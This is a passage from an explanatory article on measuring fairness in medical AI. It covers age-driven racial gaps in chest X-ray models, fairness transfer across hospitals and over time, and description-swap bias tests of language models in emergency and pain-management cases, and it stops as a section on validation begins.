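|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
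| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Resampling removed the gap at Stanford and most of the gap in Boston. Age probably mattered more than the overall rate of disease, because changing only the proportion of ill patients in a group does not change how often the model misses them. The racial gap that Sutariya and Petersen found fits this explanation, because their test set balanced diseases, but not age, across racial groups.

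Age differences between racial groups can produce a racial gap in a model's error rates. Suppose a model wrongly clears 15% of ill patients aged 40 or over and 35% of younger ones, whatever their race. If 20% of ill White patients and 40% of ill Black patients are under 40, the model wrongly clears 19% of ill White patients and 23% of ill Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's X-rays. The rates for Black patients were again 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston, which suggests that the gap depends more on the test data than on the training data. However, the same type of software labeled both datasets, so similar label errors could also produce similar gaps.

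Resampling did not remove every difference. At Stanford, sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 71% for Black patients and 77% for White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterward. AUROC after resampling was also lower for Black patients (0.85 versus 0.87), so the model seems to be worse at detecting the condition in them. In Boston, sensitivity was still five points lower for Black patients after resampling, but their AUROC was slightly higher. That looks more like the shifted scores described earlier than a worse ability to detect the condition.

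The studies agree that models make this error more often for Black patients when one threshold applies to everyone. Most of the racial gap for "no finding" seems to come from differences between the patients, mainly in age. Researchers have not settled whether the diagnoses are equally accurate across groups, and resampling cannot correct any difference in accuracy. The study by Glocker and colleagues does not explain why models miss more disease in young patients, because it balanced age between races instead of comparing age groups.

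### Adjusting for unequal health

When the model misses a Black patient's disease, that patient is harmed even if the model would also have missed the disease in a White patient of the same age. In the original Boston test, the model wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients, and a hospital with similar patients should expect similar harm. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are right that the higher miss rate disadvantages Black patients, whatever its cause.

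Differences in health can also result from injustice. If poor patients arrive with more advanced disease because they couldn't afford an earlier appointment, adjusting for the stage of disease removes the effect of that delay from the comparison. Comparing Black and White patients with the same past spending would probably have made the model that predicted health costs look fair, because Black patients had received less care for the same level of illness. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine when it is right to adjust for differences in health.

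Requiring equal error rates without any adjustment can also harm patients. In the blood test example, the hospital could raise group B's sensitivity from 60% to 92% by following up 640 of the 800 patients with low results. This would find 32 more ill people but also send 608 healthy people for further tests, while group A patients with the same results would go home. If the further test is a biopsy, this could easily do more harm than good.

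The assessor should therefore report both gaps. The hospital can use the unadjusted gap to see which patients the model will fail most often, and the adjusted gap to decide what to do about it. If a gap remains after adjusting for age and severity, the developer should look for a fault in the model or in the diagnoses. If it disappears, retraining on more patients from the affected group may not help much, and the hospital might do better to offer young patients a second test or help people see a doctor earlier.

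Assessors also need to justify the variables they adjust for. Adjusting for age is usually reasonable, because age affects how likely many diseases are and how they look on a scan. Past spending, insurance and the number of earlier visits partly reflect how well the health system has served someone, so an assessor who adjusts for them should show the result without them too.

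## Why fairness at one hospital may not carry over to another

The same model can be fair at one hospital and unfair at another because patient groups can differ between hospitals. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones, in men and women alike. At hospital A, 80% of the cases in each sex are severe, so sensitivity is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88% for both, and the model passes its fairness assessment. Hospital B then buys the model. Men there have the same mix of cases, but only 40% of the women's cases are severe, perhaps because a screening program finds their disease early. Sensitivity for women is therefore 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%, 14 points lower than for men.

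Hospital B could easily overlook this. If women make up a fifth of its ill patients, its overall sensitivity is 85%, only three percentage points lower than at hospital A.

The difference between the two hospitals is a distribution shift, which means the model is used on data that differ from the data it was developed or tested on. Researchers call the original data the source and the new hospital's data the target.

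### When a fairness result carries over

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions that guarantee the same result at a new site. Here, Y is the disease, A the patient's group, S the site and V the information the model uses. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held fixed.

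- The error rate for patients with the same inputs carries over if Y ⊥ S | V. Patients with the same test results must have the same chance of being ill at both sites.
- The demographic parity gap carries over if V ⊥ S | A. Within each group, the inputs must have the same distribution at both sites.
- The equalized odds gap carries over if V ⊥ S | Y, A. Ill patients from the same group must look alike at both sites, and so must healthy ones.

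The condition for error rates does not guarantee the same overall accuracy at both hospitals. Even if patients with identical blood results have identical risks at both, overall accuracy will be lower at hospital B if it sees more borderline results. A gap can also stay the same when a condition fails, if several changes offset one another.

In the example above, the condition for equalized odds fails because ill women at hospital B have milder disease than ill women at hospital A. It would hold if the only change were in how common the disease is. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalized odds then carries over exactly, even if the disease becomes more common in one group and not in the other. Equal predictive value generally doesn't survive this change, as the earlier example with 10% and 30% prevalence showed. Neither does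 demographic parity, because the share flagged also depends on prevalence:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

A model with 85% sensitivity and a 25% false positive rate in both sexes would flag 31% of men and 31% of women at a hospital where 10% of each are ill. At a second hospital, where 10% of men and 30% of women are ill, it would flag 31% of men and 43% of women. That is a 12-point gap, even though sensitivity and the false positive rate are still equal between the sexes. Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of each group, at both hospitals only if the changes in prevalence happen to balance. With equal error rates, prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in each group.

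This is an advantage of equalized odds for a model that a company plans to sell widely. But the advantage depends on the disease looking the same everywhere, and hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) use the term "compound shift" for a simultaneous change in several parts of the data, and they consider most real shifts compound (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*).

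### A test for which part of the data changed

Schrouff and colleagues also designed a test to find out which of these changes has happened. It needs a sample of patients with known diagnoses from both sites.

1. Draw a diagram of what causes what. For skin disease, age and sex affect which conditions people get, and all three affect what a photograph looks like.
2. For each variable in the diagram, reweight the patients so that its direct causes have the same distribution at both sites.
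3. Compare the variable's weighted average between the sites, and repeat this on many random resamples. For photographs, compare a summary, such as the predictions of a model trained on the source data.
4. If a difference remains, conclude that the site affects that variable directly.

Without the second step, a hospital with older patients would appear to have a different pattern of disease even if patients of the same age had the same conditions at both hospitals.

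When the researchers compared random portions of the same dataset, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. It also detected a shift they created by changing how many younger patients with one skin condition the data included. However, it can miss real changes in small samples, and its results depend on the diagram being right. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using it to find possible problems, not to certify that something has stayed the same.

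A newer method, from Singh, Xia and colleagues' *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), does not need a full diagram. It first tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. If so, it tests which variables could account for the fall. This can reveal a harmful change that the average conceals. For example, a model's overall accuracy might fall only from 85% to 83% while its accuracy for patients on a particular drug falls sharply.

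The second stage lists a variable as a possible explanation when the data do not rule it out, so a small sample tends to produce a longer list.

### Skin disease and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues applied their test to two models whose fairness had not carried over. The first model identified skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and tested it on 1,924 more from the same service and 1,843 from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions.

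In the US data, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, which most assessors would accept. In the Colombian data it was 12.86 points.

The test indicated that all three parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency, even after accounting for age and sex. The photographs differed in content and apparently also in number. Older women with one common type of benign growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US, though this comparison included only 18 Colombian women. None of the conditions for a guaranteed transfer held. The test doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gap, so a developer can't use it to decide which one to fix first.

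The second case involved a single hospital in Boston. The model used records from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The researchers developed it on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units and tested it on 10,442 patients from the hospital's two cardiac units.

The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both the general and the cardiac units, but its direction reversed. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was comparatively low in the general units and comparatively high in the cardiac units. An assessor who looked only at the size of the gap would have missed this reversal. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points.

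The researchers then tried to correct the age gap using only the general units' data, by adjusting the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds.

| | General units (source) | Cardiac units (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized-odds gap after the correction | almost 0 | 0.16 (0.05 before) |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups after the correction | 0.8 points (about 7 before) | 11.4 points (about 7 before) |

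The correction tripled the equalized-odds gap in the cardiac units, though a hospital that saw only the source results would have thought it a success. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will be harmless elsewhere, but this result comes from one model and one correction method, so it doesn't show that corrections usually make fairness worse.

### Thousands of chest X-ray models

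To measure how often fairness fails to carry over, which two cases can't show, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other public datasets, merged into one.

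The researchers compared the models' results in Boston with their results elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and grouping. In all 16, the models with the best AUROC in Boston also had the best AUROC elsewhere. Fairness carried over less reliably. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five combinations, meaning that the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak (below 0.5).

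The results varied greatly between tasks. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so a fairness test in Boston was an excellent guide to which models would be fairer at other sites. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50. The published P value (0.0044) corresponds to about 30 data points, which would put the true correlation between about −0.7 and −0.2. The correlation was at least 0.5 in half of the combinations, so a test at the original hospital is often informative, but a buyer doesn't know in advance whether it will be for a given model.

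These correlations describe how the models rank, not the size of their gaps. Every model could become less fair at the new site and the correlation would still be high, as long as the models kept the same order.

Yang and colleagues merged the external datasets, which can again make differences between hospitals look like differences between patient groups. Only the Stanford dataset, one of the five, recorded race, so all the racial comparisons come from it. They also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold could see quite different fairness gaps.

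To see which patients a change of site affects, they split the new gap into parts:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change in error rate for one group − change for the other

They applied this to a model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no disease. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often, with a gap (women's rate minus men's) of −0.1 points. In Boston, that error was 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. Together, these figures give a gap of 3.0 points in Boston, close to the 3.2 the researchers measured. The error rate rose much more for women, which suggests looking for differences in women's X-rays or diagnoses in Boston. The formula is only arithmetic and can't identify the cause.

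### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer who wants a model to be fair at new hospitals has to choose one using the data at hand. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and patient grouping. They kept only models whose AUROC was close to the best, then measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was at the new site than the fairest available model's.

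On average, the researchers got fairer results by choosing models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics than by choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. An internal representation is the list of numbers into which a network converts an image.

The reported P value for one version of this comparison is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank test on 42 combinations can't produce a value near that small, so the researchers presumably compared bootstrap resamples, which can be generated in any number. The finding may well be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the P value suggests.

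They favor an explanation based on demographic shortcuts, which are patterns that help a model predict a diagnosis in one dataset but have no clinical basis. For instance, if most patients with enlarged hearts at one hospital are old, a model can improve its score there by detecting signs of old age. It will tend to miss the condition in young people and raise false alarms in older ones. Relying on age would do more harm at a hospital where many patients with enlarged hearts are young.

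Several results fit this explanation. Models that encoded more demographic information had larger fairness gaps in Boston, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Training methods designed to remove shortcuts closed a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients in detecting an enlarged heart, with little loss of AUROC. One of these methods also gave the smallest average gaps at new sites. It trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's representation, and trains the model to make that prediction fail.

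Removing shortcuts had a drawback, though, because in the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can encode a patient's age without using it for the diagnosis.

### Should developers remove demographic information?

Researchers have disputed this advice since. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing demographic information can't be both effective and harmless if the model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. The argument is short:

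- An ideal model keeps only information that helps it predict the diagnosis.
- So if there is any demographic information to remove, it must have been helping.
- Removing it therefore makes the predictions worse on data of the same kind.

The exception is when the link between demographics and diagnosis will disappear at the new hospital, because removing demographic information then keeps it from misleading the model. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who saw the benefit of low demographic encoding at new sites. The advice therefore depends on a guess about the new hospital. If the disease is more common in older people everywhere, a model that ignores age loses useful information.

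In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to remove group information from a model's representation of patients. Developers can make the representation look the same across whole groups, which leads to demographic parity. They can instead make it look the same among ill patients from different groups, and separately among healthy ones, which leads to equalized odds.

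The two kinds of matching gave very different results on Dutch census data. Matching whole groups cut AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching groups separately within each outcome, the equivalent of matching ill patients with ill and healthy with healthy, gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03.

The results for chest X-rays were less alarming. The researchers made fluid in the lungs rarer among women in the data by removing half of the women who had it, then compared three models.

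| Detecting fluid in the lungs | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Whole groups matched | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Ill and healthy patients matched separately | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of removal made error rates more equal and predictive value less equal. Neither removed all the information, since a separate program could still guess a patient's sex better than chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from similarly incomplete removal. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it.

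All the X-rays came from Stanford, so these experiments did not test a new hospital. The researchers instead simulated a change of population by altering how common the outcome was in each group, using non-medical data. As the groups' outcome rates diverged, the demographic-parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with whole-group matching, while the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.05 or less with the other method. These results agree with Asiaee and Aryan's proof and don't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding about new sites, where images and patients differ in many ways at once.

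In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO, a newer type of large image model pretrained on chest X-rays. Classifiers that used only early layers encoded race least but had the largest performance gaps. If that is typical, a developer who chose the model with the least demographic information could end up with the least fair one. But the study used a single dataset and compared only AUROC, which can miss the differences in error rates that Yang and colleagues measured.

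Low demographic encoding should count, at most, as a reason to prefer one of several similarly accurate models. It can't replace a test on the new hospital's patients.

### Newer evidence from several hospitals

More recent studies also show that gaps vary between hospitals, although none of those below repeats the comparison of thousands of models at unseen sites. Lotfinia and colleagues trained each of their models on pooled data from all the hospitals, but the sex gap in false positive rate still differed greatly from one hospital to another.

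| Source of the X-rays | Models with a significant sex gap in false positive rate | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 93 of 117 | 11,179 |
| Stanford | 55 of 117 | 9,810 |
| Alicante, Spain | 46 of 54 | 13,438 |
| Bethesda, Maryland | 0 of 54 | 2,797 |

Sample size may explain part of this pattern, because the dataset with no significant gaps is the smallest. The models also covered fewer diseases in Alicante and Bethesda. The larger racial gap in Boston may partly reflect the comparison there, which covered more racial groups than the one at Stanford. Even so, training on data from every hospital did not make the models equally fair at all of them.

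*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men than for women in three public datasets, but the size of the gap varied and was smaller in the two with more balanced numbers of men and women. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined newer models that learn from images paired with text. On the Boston data, these models also showed gaps between age groups and mostly smaller ones by sex and race, so the newer design had not eliminated the problem.

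Researchers in many fields of medicine may not have the data to tell whether fairness carries over between hospitals. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review of 78 studies on AI for fetal ultrasound, found that 27 tested a model at an outside center and 11 compared its performance between groups of mothers. So at most 11 of the studies checked fairness at a second center.

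### Changes over time

A hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping also change, so a model that was fair when the hospital bought it may not stay fair. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They studied 1,739,666 operations in the US veterans' health system. They used the data from 2013 to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured each model's performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

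Some gaps stayed stable for the whole decade, including the racial gap in the readmission model's accuracy, but others grew. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more steeply for Black patients. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.

A fairness gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for one group. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, so the gap between them narrowed. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have recorded this as an improvement.

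The researchers also tested whether routine maintenance solves the problem. They used recent data to adjust each model's predicted risks whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated, which happened two to six times per model. The adjustments brought the sex gap in accuracy back to near its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia. For pneumonia, they also improved calibration more for men than for women, which undid the narrowing of the calibration gap between them. Men had about ten times as many operations as women, so an adjustment based on all patients mostly reflects how well the model fits men.

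Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. Their data also come from a national system rather than one hospital, so some of the drift could reflect changes in which hospitals performed the operations. A single hospital would find such drift much harder to detect, because few of its patients would have the outcome each quarter. If 1% of patients die within 30 days, as in this study, a hospital that operates on 500 women a quarter would have about five deaths to estimate the model's sensitivity for women from.

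## Testing language models by changing the patient's description

Every test described so far requires past patients with known diagnoses. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, take text as input, so they can instead be given a description-swap test. An assessor can write up one emergency case, describe the patient as a White man in one copy and a Black woman in another, and compare the model's answers.

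Both copies contain the same symptoms, so a different mix of patients can't explain a difference in the answers. The assessor doesn't need a correct diagnosis, which avoids label bias, and can write any number of cases about a group that is rare in hospital records. But the test doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that recommended sending every heart attack patient home would pass. The eczema model from the earlier example, which relies on redness, would also pass if the written case mentioned red patches regardless of the patient's race.

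A changed answer isn't always a fault, either. Abdominal pain in a woman can mean an ectopic pregnancy, so a different answer for a man may be correct. The assessor has to decide in advance which differences would be justified. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences that are acceptable in its own tests. Patients who speak little English may be given earlier follow-up, but pain relief may not differ by type of insurance.

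### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, one without a label and 31 with labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation.

The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after correction for multiple testing.

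It is harder to say which of these differences would harm patients. Urgent care wastes time and can lead to risky procedures when a patient doesn't need it, but it could save a patient whose illness doctors would otherwise have underestimated. The imaging result is easier to judge, because income doesn't affect whether a given set of symptoms calls for a scan.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times on each model and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Individual answers could still have changed often, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. A model might recommend a scan for 50 of 100 patients in every run, but not for the same 50. Random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over 1,000 cases, so they don't undermine the main findings. They matter more for studies that simply count how many answers changed.

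In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, regardless of why the patient had come in. GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

### How often an unchanged question gets a different answer

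Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this variation in an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps. For each patient, the agent judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, chose pain relief and planned follow-up.

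The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. They compared every pair of runs of the same case, which gave 4,320 comparisons (16 cases × 6 decisions × 45 pairs). The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for whether to advise caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

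Five other models gave very different results.

| Model | Run-to-run disagreement at default settings (95% interval) | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% (0.4% to 5.5%) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% (3.7% to 9.6%) | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% (5.6% to 11.7%) | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% (6.8% to 12.6%) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% (18.1% to 24.8%) | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% (19.4% to 28.4%) | 2.7% |

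Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, a model always picks the most likely word, which removed the disagreement for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A fifth model, gpt-oss-20b, ran on a company's servers, and its answers still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature zero. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change rounding errors enough to change a word.

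An assessor can't rely on tests at temperature zero if the hospital will use a higher setting. Suppose that at the hospital's setting, changing the patient's description raises the probability of admission from 49% to 51%. The change would affect only about one patient in 50, but at temperature zero it could flip the decision every time.

Another remedy is to run the model five times and take the majority answer. This cut the main model's disagreement from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps much more with clear decisions than with close ones. If the model recommends admission for a given case 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes disagree less than 2% of the time. If it recommends admission 40% of the time, voting only reduces disagreement from 48% to 43%. Voting helps patients only if the hospital also uses it.

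These figures are a good reason to measure run-to-run disagreement, but they don't predict it for any particular product. An earlier attempt with four cases gave 13.6% instead of 8.7%, and 16 cases is still very few. Four of the six models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers could not record the settings of the two Claude models or verify which versions they had used. A hospital's system may also add guidelines and safety checks that change the decisions.

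### Why counting changed answers can hide bias

Let p be the probability that a model recommends an opioid with the original description, and q the probability with the changed one. Two runs with the original description disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with the changed description disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each gives different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals p + q − 2pq. The average of the two disagreement rates is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, or (q − p)². Therefore:

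expected rate of changed answers = average run-to-run disagreement + (q − p)²

The expected rate of changed answers exceeds average run-to-run disagreement by the square of the difference between p and q, so a small difference produces a much smaller excess. Suppose the probability of an opioid is 0.5 with the original description (p) and 0.6 with the changed one (q). Run-to-run disagreement is then 50% with the original description and 48% with the changed one, an average of 49%. The expected rate of changed answers is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, only one percentage point above that average, even though ten more patients in every hundred would get an opioid under the changed description.

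An assessor who measured disagreement between repeated runs only for the original description would miss even that, because both rates would be 50%. If the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.6 for the original description and 0.7 for the changed one, the rate of changed answers (46%) is lower than the rate of disagreement for the original description (48%).

This makes some published results hard to interpret. Young and Matthews (2026) cite their own earlier audit in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In that audit, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. The audit did not report how often the same decisions changed between identical runs, so we can't tell from the percentages how much of the change was due to gender. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient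 as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning the original description changed 5. They later found that some of the prompts in the pilot had different wording, so even this comparison is unsound.

A paired test of direction does much better. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and 1,000 independent cases, about 300 answers change from no to yes and 200 from yes to no. If the description had no effect, the 500 changes would split evenly, 250 each way, give or take about 22, so the observed split is strong evidence of an effect. The total number of changes is not strong evidence, because run-to-run disagreement alone would produce about 490, give or take 31. McNemar's test is the standard version of this comparison and needs only one run per description for each case.

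The test needs many cases, because a real model makes most decisions the same way every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a ten-point effect using the disagreement rates of their main model. The test detected it in 94% of trials with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and almost none with 16.

Opposite effects can still cancel out. A model might recommend opioids more readily for Black patients with fractures and less readily for Black patients with back pain. In a simulation where the description raised the probability by ten percentage points in half the cases and lowered it by ten in the rest, the test detected an effect in only 5% of trials with 300 cases. An assessor who suspects this can plan separate tests for different kinds of cases. The alternative is to run each case many times with each description, which is expensive. By the earlier formula for small patient groups, detecting a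 ten-point effect in a single case where the model recommends opioids about half the time takes about 400 runs per description.

### Names, dialect and explicit labels

Many of these tests state the patient's race explicitly, but in practice a model may receive only a name or a particular way of writing. Young and Matthews compared explicit labels with names in decisions about pain, for which US doctors undertreat minority patients. They tested 17 models, mostly small or mid-sized, in 24 configurations. All configurations answered six cases the researchers had prepared, and most also answered 50 written by a clinician. The cases included patients of four races and both sexes.

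The models did not show the human pattern. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale of 0 to 10, and 237 of 238 differences on the clinician's cases were within a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less certain because differences of up to about 16 percentage points remained possible on the clinician's cases. Six differences were significant within a single model, and all six favored Black patients.

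The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's description did. One model recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when accessed through a company's servers than when a compressed version ran on the researchers' computer. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Either way, a hospital can't rely on a test of a different setup from the one it will use.

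Two details of the study show how the design of a test can create or hide a gap between groups. Gemma 3 appeared to rate pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings similar to everyone else's. If the researchers had used only the name Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers. Changing the patient's description in those cases could hardly have revealed a difference, because the models were mostly repeating the patient's rating.

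Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared more ways of indicating who the user is. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, asking for advice on salaries, legal questions or whether to see a doctor about a symptom. They indicated race with an explicit label, a name, African American dialect or an earlier conversation.

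In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the more favorable answers. An assessor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. But many of the differences were small. For OLMo 2, the model most affected by dialect, favorable answers or salary figures differed by 4% to 8%.

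A model can pass a test with names because it doesn't associate the names with race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Dialect can also change a model's answers without any guess about race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, but its answers still changed, perhaps because of sentence structure or vocabulary. Whatever the cause, a patient who writes that way would get different advice.

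### Do these tests predict behavior in real use?

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, often measure whether a model still chooses the correct answer after the patient's description changes. *FairMedQA* (2025) found that accuracy differed between groups by 3 percentage points for GPT-5 and by more than 19 for the worst of the 12 models tested. The gap was 8 points smaller for GPT-5 Mini than for GPT-4.1 Mini. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* found no significant change in accuracy when the patient's gender or ethnicity changed.

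OpenAI's newer models look fairer on the first of these benchmarks, but Omar and colleagues found GPT-5 no better than GPT-4o on emergency decisions. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they compared different models and measured different things. An exam question has one right answer, and a model that knows the answer may give it whoever the patient is. The patient's description has more room to influence decisions such as whether to add a mental health assessment. Much of a doctor's work involves decisions like these, so I'd give the emergency cases more weight.

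A model's explanation can also change while its answer stays the same. For example, the explanation might make different assumptions about whether the patient will take medication as prescribed (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). A test that records only the answer would miss this change, but a doctor reading the explanation might treat the patient differently.

The type of writing task can also matter. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked one small model to write about people of different sexes and religions. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four groups when the model continued a story, but exceeded that rate for none of the groups when it wrote a personnel memo. These tasks were not medical, but the results suggest that a test with one-word answers may poorly predict how a model writes clinical notes.

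Developers publish some bias results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but these have little to do with patients. The bias section of OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has one test, first-person fairness, which concerns how a chatbot treats its own users. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a multiple-choice benchmark of social stereotypes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly to its earlier models on bias and integrity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes HealthBench, which grades the quality of health answers. None of these is a description-swap test of clinical decisions. The tests by Omar and colleagues and by Tonneau and colleagues stop at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so they can't establish how later models behave.

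Real medical notes also contain much more than a patient's race and sex. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit in which a psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Other triage studies, including *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), did find gaps that depended on sex and race together. A model that treats short, tidy cases equally may therefore still treat patients unequally when given their full records.

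If changing the patient's description consistently shifts a model's answers in one direction, that is good evidence that the model reacts to the description, even if the cases are invented. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that patients will get equal care. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team behind the 1,000-case test plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals. A hospital can already run a more realistic test by swapping descriptions in its own anonymized notes, but to find out which patients the model fails, it would still have to compare error rates across groups of real patients.

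## How to validate a fairness measurement across data distributions

A sound validation deals with the sources of error described so far in a fixed order, because later steps usually can't repair a mistake in an early one. For a diagnostic model that a developer wants to sell to many hospitals, the steps are:

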